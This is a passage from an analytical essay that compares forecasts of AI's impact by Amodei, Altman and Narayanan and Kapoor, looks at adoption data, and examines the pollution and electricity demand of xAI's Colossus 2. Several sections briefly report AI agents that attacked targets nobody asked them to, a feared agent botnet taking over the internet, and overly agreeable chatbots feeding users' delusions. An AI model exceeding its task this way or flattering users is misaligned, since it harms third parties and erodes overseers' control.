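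Amodei rejects two extreme answers. One is that the geniuses would transform the world within seconds or days, which is what he means by "the Singularity". The other is that they would add very little, because social obstacles and shortages of data already determine the pace of progress. He says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised this concern, though he doubts either fully believes it.

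Amodei's main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. The AI would have to do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

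He expects this "compressed 21st century" to bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, an end to most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. To arrive at the list, he asks what people would achieve unaided in a century, but some of the items go further than that. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. After a hundred years at that pace, the rate would be

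0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

of its present level, a fall of 87%. Amodei thinks a fall of 95% or more is possible, which would take about 148 years at the same pace. The lifespan of 150 is more doubtful. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and saving children doesn't require any change in how adults age. Amodei admits the difference and extends the trend anyway.

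Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend so much on human decisions. He hopes that about half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in the same period. If the population stayed the same, income per person would rise from his figure of $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's.

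Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. It could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, so he wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. In the long run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system stops making sense, and he doesn't claim to know what should replace it.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

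Amodei suggests asking about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, so its marginal return to pilots is zero until it buys more planes. Amodei lists five things that can limit the benefit of intelligence.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
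- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and governments.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

In chaotic systems, the returns can fall steeply. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, halving the initial error gains one more day of useful forecasts, and making it a thousand times smaller gains only about ten.

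Waiting time is a bottleneck like those Thorstad describes in AI development. If a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for cells to grow, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times as fast. But Amodei is interested in what a limited speed-up would achieve, and a tenfold speed-up in medicine would save a great many lives. He also points out that researchers can work on many projects at once. If a treatment needs five experiments in a row and each takes a year, a million geniuses can't finish it in less than five years, but they could develop a hundred such treatments at the same time. This is why he can imagine a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one.

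Some of the limits may also loosen with time. Better laboratory models could replace some animal experiments, and more effective drugs need smaller trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Amodei doesn't show how quickly such improvements would come, and ageing is an especially hard case because, as he concedes, medicine might double the human lifespan within his ten-year timeframe without anyone knowing it yet.

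Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI itself. In a footnote, he wrote that AI would probably help to create more powerful AI, but less than readers might imagine, because other factors would eventually limit the effect. He thought the resulting pace of change was probably close to the fastest society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Two years later, Amodei was much more worried about self-improvement. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This weakens the reassurance in the footnote but doesn't contradict his view of medicine, since AI research can speed up while clinical trials remain slow.

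Amodei still thought that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. His 2024 essay gave the same dates if powerful AI arrived early, so he hasn't pushed the forecast back. The forecast depends on powerful AI arriving about now, but in January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could still be two years away. That companion essay is about the dangers of the same powerful AI: machines that seize power, autocratic states that use AI for repression, and individuals who build biological weapons.

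The other reason for his September essay was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps.

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
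2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believed that with current models, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

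In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable but proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on future models. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the AI industry, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

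The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by how short the voluntary wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, whereas six of the length proposed for the law would total 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei says would help. Both totals overstate the delay, because the company can continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

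### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman uses the word "singularity", which Amodei avoids. He writes that humanity is already "past the event horizon", but that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Eden takes the metaphor to mean that nobody can foresee what lies past the horizon, whereas Altman describes it in some detail.

Altman argues that a set of loops that reinforce one another drives the transformation. AI tools help researchers find better algorithms and hardware, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Income from AI pays for more data centres. Later, robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots and chips. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of electricity, and he says the average ChatGPT query uses only 0.34 watt-hours.

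Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He suggests that by 2035 the world might be starting to colonise space or using fast connections between brains and computers. He says much less than Amodei about what could slow this down. He considers the change gentle because people get used to it. They are amazed when AI writes a good paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He compares progress to an exponential curve, which looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it.

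The comparison shows that the curve has no sudden bend, but people can cope with a smooth change only if it is slow enough. Altman's evidence is how well people adapted between 2020 and 2025. Yet he also raises the possibility that AI will do a decade's worth of research in a month, 120 times the normal speed. At that rate, even on a smooth curve, 36 decades' worth of research would be done in the time a legislature took to pass a law if it needed three years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks Altman for publishing his views but accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, in Mowshowitz's view, the default outcome is clearly not fine. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* treats the essay more favourably but also presents it as an attempt to persuade as well as inform.

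Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that a small flaw in a system can do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use it. He wants researchers to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably do what people want over the long term. He then wants companies to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He doesn't say what should happen if superintelligence arrives before researchers solve that problem.

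In July 2026, Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an objection from Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who thinks a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman's version is harder to test than Jackson's, because if the singularity comes gradually while daily life continues as usual, almost any new AI ability can count as a sign of it.

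Altman became more cautious that autumn. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed with Amodei about the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. He had ended his 2025 essay by hoping that humanity would pass through superintelligence "uneventfully".

Amodei's and Altman's commercial interests don't all favour the same position. Talk of a country of geniuses attracts investors, while talk of a gentle transition may discourage strict regulation. A slowdown could reduce a leading company's sales but also protect its lead. Outlook India noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower progress. Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that AI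 companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their technology. These interests don't show that either man is wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from outside the companies.

### Altman's dated predictions

Altman wrote that 2025 had already brought agents capable of real cognitive work and that programming would never be the same. He was partly describing what he could already see, and his account has held up. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies.

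Altman predicted that 2026 would bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and in mathematics he seems to have been right. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These checks matter because the claim comes from Altman's own company. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

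The evidence from biology is less clear. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude could have contributed a new insight without making the whole discovery, but an outsider would need to know exactly what the group had told it to judge whether it did.

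Altman predicts that in 2027 robots "may" do tasks in the real world. This prediction isn't due yet, and it is too vague to test because robots already weld cars and clean floors. A better test would be whether one robot could do a range of unfamiliar household jobs without help. He also predicts that in 2030 one person will get much more done than in 2020, which depends on what people finish as well as on what AI can do.

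### Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think that transformative effects will take decades, even if AI continues to improve quickly. They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, application turns them into useful products, and adoption brings the products into people's work and lives. In a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan divided adoption into early adoption and adaptation. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is an application. Early adoption starts when individuals make simple apps with the editor. Adaptation would come much later, when people might expect software tailored to each of them.

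Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors. In an exchange with Kurzweil, More made a similar point about office computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to concentrate on how AI is used, because both the benefits and the risks appear there. They don't expect this to be easy. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that weren't slow, while regulation or some other outside constraint still holds up the rest.

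Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI's social effects are hard to predict. Most observers didn't foresee the spread of AI companions or the delusions some people developed after talking to overly agreeable chatbots. They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to react quickly to harms that nobody predicted. They also think that people can keep AI under control without solving the alignment problem, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The events of July 2026 make that claim look overstated, although OpenAI eventually stopped its agents. A review on the legal website Jotwell points out that their argument against laws for distant dangers doesn't apply to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

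### Their critics

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, starting with slow diffusion and speed limits on AI progress. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, reads them as expecting safety concerns to keep people from using advanced AI for a very long time, perhaps decades.

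Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but their access to it is weak evidence of how often they use it or what for. Most American doctors report using AI, for example, but that includes using it to transcribe notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

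The last example also shows that a barrier to adoption can disappear quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users had been slow to pick the better model from a menu, and OpenAI solved the problem by changing the product. A company can't change a hospital's legal liability or reorganise a factory by updating its product, so the argument for slow diffusion is much stronger for those changes.

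The critics also asked why the essay says so little about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In September 2025, they thought the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own measure, though people still supervised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if developers achieved recursive self-improvement.

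Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction that is easier to test. They expect AI to have no meaningful advantage over trained people in forecasting political events or in persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity costs money but isn't necessarily against the giver's interests, so the study doesn't refute the prediction, but it does make it harder to believe that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasive ability.

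### Adoption and output in 2026

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) includes Census figures showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured with the same question. At a steady six percentage points a year, the share would reach 80% in about ten years. If adoption follows a logistic curve with the growth seen in those eight months, it would take about seven years.

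A decade is slow compared with the transformation Altman describes for the 2030s, but faster than "decades". But the Census figure measures only whether a firm uses AI, and a firm can say yes because a few employees draft letters with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about individuals, citing a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They expect the reorganisation of work to take longest, and the Census question doesn't measure it.

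Programming is a better test, because programmers took up AI early and their products are easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, September 2026). At the upper figure, that means each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

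Bottlenecks could explain a gap of this size. If writing code accounts for 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build could easily account for the other 64%. But programmers may also be making more small changes or writing code they later throw away, in which case the 180% increase in activity overstates the increase in useful work. Downloads did not rise, which suggests that even finished programs may not bring much benefit if people have no use for them.

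These findings count against an immediate transformation, but they fit the accounts of Amodei and of Narayanan and Kapoor, who all expect the slow parts of a job to limit the fast ones. They disagree about how long those limits will last. Amodei thinks AI will gradually find ways around many of them, for instance by doing the testing as well as the coding. If he is right, releases should start to catch up with coding activity over the next few years. If the gap stays as wide while the models improve, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

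### Where the weak reading ends

Amodei and Altman both describe a limited pace of change, but not always a limited outcome. Most of Amodei's forecasts fit the weak reading, including an end to most cancer and very fast growth in poor countries. But he also suggests that people who live to 150 might gain enough time for medicine to let them live as long as they want. This is Kurzweil's longevity escape velocity, which belongs to the strong reading even if it comes gradually. Amodei also considers mind uploading almost certainly possible in principle, though probably not within the ten years his forecast covers. Altman expects that some people will "plug in" to computers and that "the merge happens slowly".

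Narayanan and Kapoor stay within present human limits, but they deny that there will be a break. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, quotes their statement that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact". They expect something on the scale of electricity or the Industrial Revolution, with serious risks and benefits, unlike those who deny the hypothesis because they expect AI to add very little. They differ from the weak reading because they believe the history of earlier technologies is still a good guide to this one. The weak reading holds that at some point it stops being a good guide, because machines take over much of the inventing, deciding and acting.

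The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and warns that AI may be very different from a normal technology. Someone could accept every figure that Narayanan and Kapoor give for adoption and still expect a break with the past, because a change can be slow and still be unlike anything that earlier technologies brought. Electric motors took decades to transform factories, but they never pursued goals against their owners' wishes, as AI might.

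Their denial also covers a limited period. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they don't know what comes after it, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers.

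## Environmental cost: xAI's Colossus data centres and the demand for electricity

The data centres behind AI already use a great deal of electricity. One of the largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built it to train its chatbot, Grok, after building a smaller data centre called Colossus in the same city. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and turned it into a division called SpaceXAI.

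Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks the site's construction using satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. By June 2026 the site had computing hardware that could draw 946 megawatts (MW), and the whole facility had cost $35.8 billion. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use it too. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first in the world by power in September, but by November Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it.

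### What 946 megawatts means

If the hardware ran at full capacity all year, it would use

946 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 million MWh,

or 8.3 terawatt-hours (TWh). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, so one site of this size would equal 1.7% of the total. The city of San Diego uses less, about 800 MW on average.

The real figure could be higher or lower. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that data centres don't always run at full capacity, and that about one in five of its estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. The 946 MW figure also excludes cooling. For a company like SpaceXAI, Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other overheads raise peak demand by 40%. If Colossus 2 ran at that level all year, it would use 11.6 TWh, or 2.4% of the 2025 total.

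The IEA projects that data centres will use about 945 to 950 TWh in 2030, nearly double the 2025 figure. Reaching that level would take growth of about 14% a year, or roughly 55 more sites like Colossus 2. Data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity, but they are concentrated in a few countries. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that they already use 4 to 5% of American electricity, and cites a projection of 9 to 17% by 2030. That range is too wide for power companies to know how much to build.

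### Gas turbines in Southaven

The Memphis grid couldn't supply Colossus 2 as soon as xAI wanted, so the company put portable gas turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let them run for up to a year without an air permit. Campaigners counted at least 27 turbines in April 2026. In *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, Stanciuc (2026) found a higher number in regulators' emails, and by the end of July the company acknowledged 69. Together they could produce about 1,775 MW, as much as one of the state's largest power stations.

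Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, estimated that the original 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and later estimated that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons. No court has tested either estimate. Myers reports in *Study: Southaven Power Plant Emissions 19 Times Permit Level* that researchers using a NASA satellite estimated that emissions since February had averaged about 19 times what the state permit anticipates. The satellite measures all the pollution over an area, so the researchers had to separate the plant's share from that of traffic and other industry.

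SpaceXAI answers that local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026). This could be true even if the emissions are very high. Permits limit what a particular plant emits, while Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) standards limit the concentration of pollutants in the air, which also depends on the wind and on where the monitors stand.

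Residents complain about noise as well as fumes. Gaffney interviewed Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house in Southaven about eleven years ago and now hears a constant drone like a plane taking off. It keeps her children awake, and she doubts that the family could afford to move. The company built a $7 million sound wall, but it has done little to help. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) reports that other residents are suing over the noise, which they call "inescapable and pervasive". Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the people who live within five miles on the Tennessee side are Black.

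Much of the pollution seems to have been avoidable. In 2025 the NAACP made a similar complaint about 35 turbines at the first Colossus. Bug's *Južnjački aktivisti protiv xAI-ja, budućeg najvećeg AI podatkovnog centra na svijetu*, a Croatian report on the complaint, gives an estimate of 1,200 to 2,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without extra pollution controls and 177 tons with them, a reduction of 85 to 92%. xAI later removed 20 of the turbines and obtained permits for the other 15.

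Potential revenue helps explain the hurry. The research firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, 946 MW would earn about $26 million a day. Fines are small by comparison. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* describes a separate case in which the company started building without permits for controlling polluted rainwater. SpaceXAI told investors that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, which Colossus 2 would earn in about six hours at that rate.

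### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private citizens sue polluters. The main technical question is whether a turbine on a flatbed trailer counts as "mobile" and so needs no permit as a stationary source of pollution. Mississippi's regulator accepted that such turbines are mobile, but the EPA rejected that argument in January, as did Judge Debra Brown on 30 October, because the turbines don't propel themselves and nobody intends them to move while they operate. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she also dismissed the company's claim that such citizen suits are unconstitutional.

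The US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side in June. It argued that the lawsuit threatened national security, because the armed forces use a version of Grok, and that the government could end the suit on its own. Brown disagreed on 19 October. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* quotes her as saying she did not consider the security concerns "relevant". The government asked for permission to appeal on 30 November (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

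Brown has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. As of early November, she had also not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Mississippi's regulator says her reasoning doesn't bind it.

SpaceXAI has agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. A permanent 1,200 MW plant with 41 turbines will replace them. Campaigners challenged the plant's permit, but the state board upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

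Colossus 2 also has a connection to the public grid. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports Musk's claim that the connection will provide almost another gigawatt (1,000 MW), though the utility hasn't confirmed the figure. Skidmore expects the grid power to support two more buildings, although the company could have used it to burn less gas in Southaven.

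### A small query and a large total

Sam Altman has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), so little that the data centres' demand for electricity looks puzzling. Independent evidence suggests that his figure is about right for a short text exchange. Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query in February 2025. Google reported a median of 0.24 Wh for text prompts to its Gemini assistant in August 2025, though this is also a company's figure for its own product. Twenty queries a day at Altman's figure would use about 2.5 kWh a year, much less than 0.1% of the electricity an average American household uses.

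But Altman didn't explain what counts as an average query, and harder requests can use far more energy. Epoch AI estimated that a query with a document of around 200 pages attached uses roughly 40 Wh. In *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), Jegham and colleagues estimated that a long request to some reasoning models uses more than 33 Wh.

OpenAI said in July 2025 that users sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 Wh each, they would use

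2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 ≈ 0.31 TWh a year,

less than a twenty-fifth of what Colossus 2 could use. To account for 8.3 TWh, every person on Earth would have to send about eight such queries a day. Short conversations therefore explain only a little of the demand. Companies also use computing power to train new models, test research ideas, make video and run agents. An agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task, and each call can include a long record of its earlier work.

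Altman's figure can help someone decide whether to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, but it is much less useful to a power company, which also has to supply the electricity for everything else.

### Water, waste and metals

A data centre's water use depends heavily on its design. Many sites cool their hardware by evaporating water, but Colossus 2 uses air-cooled equipment, which saves water but uses more electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed around 800 billion.

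Companies can get very different figures for water use by counting different things. Google reported 0.26 millilitres for a median Gemini prompt, which covers only the cooling of its own data centres. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for an answer of about a page, including the water used in power generation and hardware manufacture. Both are small amounts for one answer, but Mistral's is more than 170 times as large. Even an accurate national total is little help in judging the effect on a particular town, which depends on how much water the town has to spare.

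AI hardware also becomes waste after a few years. In *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence*, Wang and colleagues (2024) projected that generative AI servers would produce 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of waste between 2020 and 2030. According to the United Nations, the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, of which only 22% was documented as properly recycled. AI accounts for a small share of electronic waste so far, but that share is growing quickly. Wang and colleagues found that using servers for longer and reusing their parts could reduce the waste considerably.

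Good data on mining is scarcer. In one well-known example, a Microsoft data centre near Chicago contains about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity. If Colossus 2 used copper at the same rate, it would contain about 25,500 tonnes, roughly 0.1% of a year's world production. Copper ore often contains less than 1% copper, so mines would have had to dig up well over 2.5 million tonnes of ore. The IEA is more concerned about gallium, a metal used in power electronics, because almost all of the refined supply comes from China and data centres could need about a tenth of that supply by 2030.

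### Kurzweil's answer on energy

Ray Kurzweil regards environmental harm of this kind as temporary. Computers need less energy per calculation each year, and solar power grows exponentially, so he expects clean energy to become cheap and abundant well before the Singularity.

The record of the 2010s supports him on efficiency. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that computing in the world's data centres grew by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%. Part of this efficiency gain came from better chips. The rest came from better cooling and from moving programs from half-idle office servers to large, well-run data centres, which companies can do only once.

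Then AI arrived, and efficiency fell behind. The first Colossus opened in September 2024 with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2 now has the computing power of 1,112,000 of them. An H100 server draws up to 1.28 kilowatts per chip, whereas Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts for the same amount of computing. The new hardware is therefore 1.5 times as efficient. But the owner installed 11.1 times as much computing power, so the demand for electricity rose by a factor of

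11.1 / 1.5 ≈ 7.4

in 21 months. The same thing has happened across the industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It has also estimated that the leading chips become only about 40% more efficient each year.

Software can improve much faster than chips. Google said that the energy needed for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. According to the IEA, data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17%.

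### The rebound effect

The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had not reduced Britain's use of coal. They made steam power cheaper, so factories used more of it. Economists now call this the rebound effect. Suppose computing becomes twice as efficient and its price halves as a result. If people respond by using 1.4 times as much computing, electricity use falls to 70% of its old level, and the rebound has cancelled 40% of the expected saving. If they use three times as much, electricity use rises by half.

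Jevons's explanation doesn't quite fit Colossus 2, because electricity is a small part of its cost. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, its 8.3 TWh of electricity a year costs about $0.5 billion. The facility cost $35.8 billion, or $7.2 billion a year if it lasts five years. Halving the electricity bill would cut the total annual cost by only about 3%, and such a small discount wouldn't attract many new customers.

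The rebound probably comes from the shortage of power instead. Suppose a company can get only 1,000 MW. If its next chips do twice as much work per watt, it will fill the site with them, sell twice as much computing and still use 1,000 MW. More efficient chips will reduce electricity use only if customers stop wanting more computing or regulators limit how much power the company can have.

None of this proves that efficiency caused the increase in demand. Investors might have built Colossus 2 even with older chips, because they expect AI to become very profitable. But Kurzweil's answer requires total energy use to fall, or at least become harmless, and efficiency alone hasn't achieved that since the AI boom began.

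### Solar power

Kurzweil's case for solar power is better. In 2011 he said that solar power was doubling every two years and needed only eight more doublings to meet all the world's energy needs, which implies a date of about 2027. According to the research group Ember, solar generation grew from about 65 TWh in 2011 to 2,131 TWh in 2024. That is five doublings in thirteen years, or one every 2.6 years, a little slower than he expected but still very fast.

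He was much further off about the result. Solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Even eight doublings from the 2011 level would have supplied only about three-quarters of the electricity the world produced in 2011.

The world's solar panels generated 474 TWh more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, slightly more than the entire increase in data centres' electricity demand that the IEA projects between 2025 and 2030. In principle, solar power can grow fast enough to cover AI's needs. But electric cars, heating and air conditioning need that electricity too, and solar power used by a new data centre doesn't replace power from an old coal plant.

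A data centre also runs at night, when solar panels produce no power. Panels in a sunny place produce on average about a quarter of their maximum output, so running Colossus 2 on sunlight alone would take almost 3,800 MW of panels and enough batteries to last through the night and cloudy weather. Gas turbines were quicker to install than that many panels and batteries.

SpaceX hopes to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. IBTimes UK's *'Probably Reaches 8 to 10GW'* reports that American regulators conditionally authorised up to a million satellites for this purpose in November 2026. The company has until 2033 to get the first satellite working and until 2040 to launch them all. On the ground, it has applied to build about 4,300 MW of natural gas fuel cells for a new computing campus in Texas.

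### Emissions that AI might save

AI could also reduce emissions elsewhere. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions by the equivalent of about 5% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2035. Electricity for data centres caused about 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel at the time. If both figures are right, AI could prevent several times the emissions it causes, even if data centres' electricity use grows a lot.

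But the 0.5% is more reliable than the 5%, because data centres are already emitting it, while the 5% depends on companies and governments taking steps that most haven't taken. The IEA itself saw no momentum towards such wide adoption and warned that the effect might be marginal. Its estimate also doesn't rule out another rebound, since an airline that saves fuel can lower its fares and fly more people.

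The best evidence comes from small trials. In 2016, Google's DeepMind used machine learning to control the cooling of a data centre and cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. In 2023, American Airlines pilots used AI forecasts on 70 test flights to avoid air where long-lasting, heat-trapping contrails form. Satellite images showed 54% fewer contrails than on comparable flights. These results may not hold for every building or airline.

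They also came from small, specialised systems, not from chatbots like those trained at Colossus 2. A city could use AI to time its traffic lights without the gas turbines in Southaven. Crediting Colossus 2 with any savings would require evidence that Grok, or another model trained there, made them possible. If gas supplied all of its 8.3 TWh, at the American average of about 0.44 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the site would emit around 3.6 million tonnes a year.

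### Temporary or lasting costs

On the weak reading, these harms last as long as AI does and must be weighed against limited benefits. A data centre may well be worth it if it helps to develop a good cancer drug, but most of the people who get the drug don't live beside the turbines. Governments know how to deal with this kind of problem. They can require pollution controls, tax emissions, and make companies pay for new power lines and compensate the neighbours.

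On Kurzweil's strong reading, an end to ageing would far outweigh a few years of polluting power, and any delay would mean more deaths. This is a reason to build quickly, but it does little to justify leaving out pollution controls. Colossus 2 is such a small part of the world's computing that waiting a few months for cleaner equipment there would hardly have changed the date of the Singularity.

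Kurzweil may also be right that energy will eventually be clean and abundant, but the harm done before then could still be permanent for some people. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries unless someone removes it. A child in Southaven who develops asthma in 2026 may have it for life unless Kurzweil's medical predictions also come true.

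## Unequal access to enhancement: brain implants, embryo selection and restricted AI models

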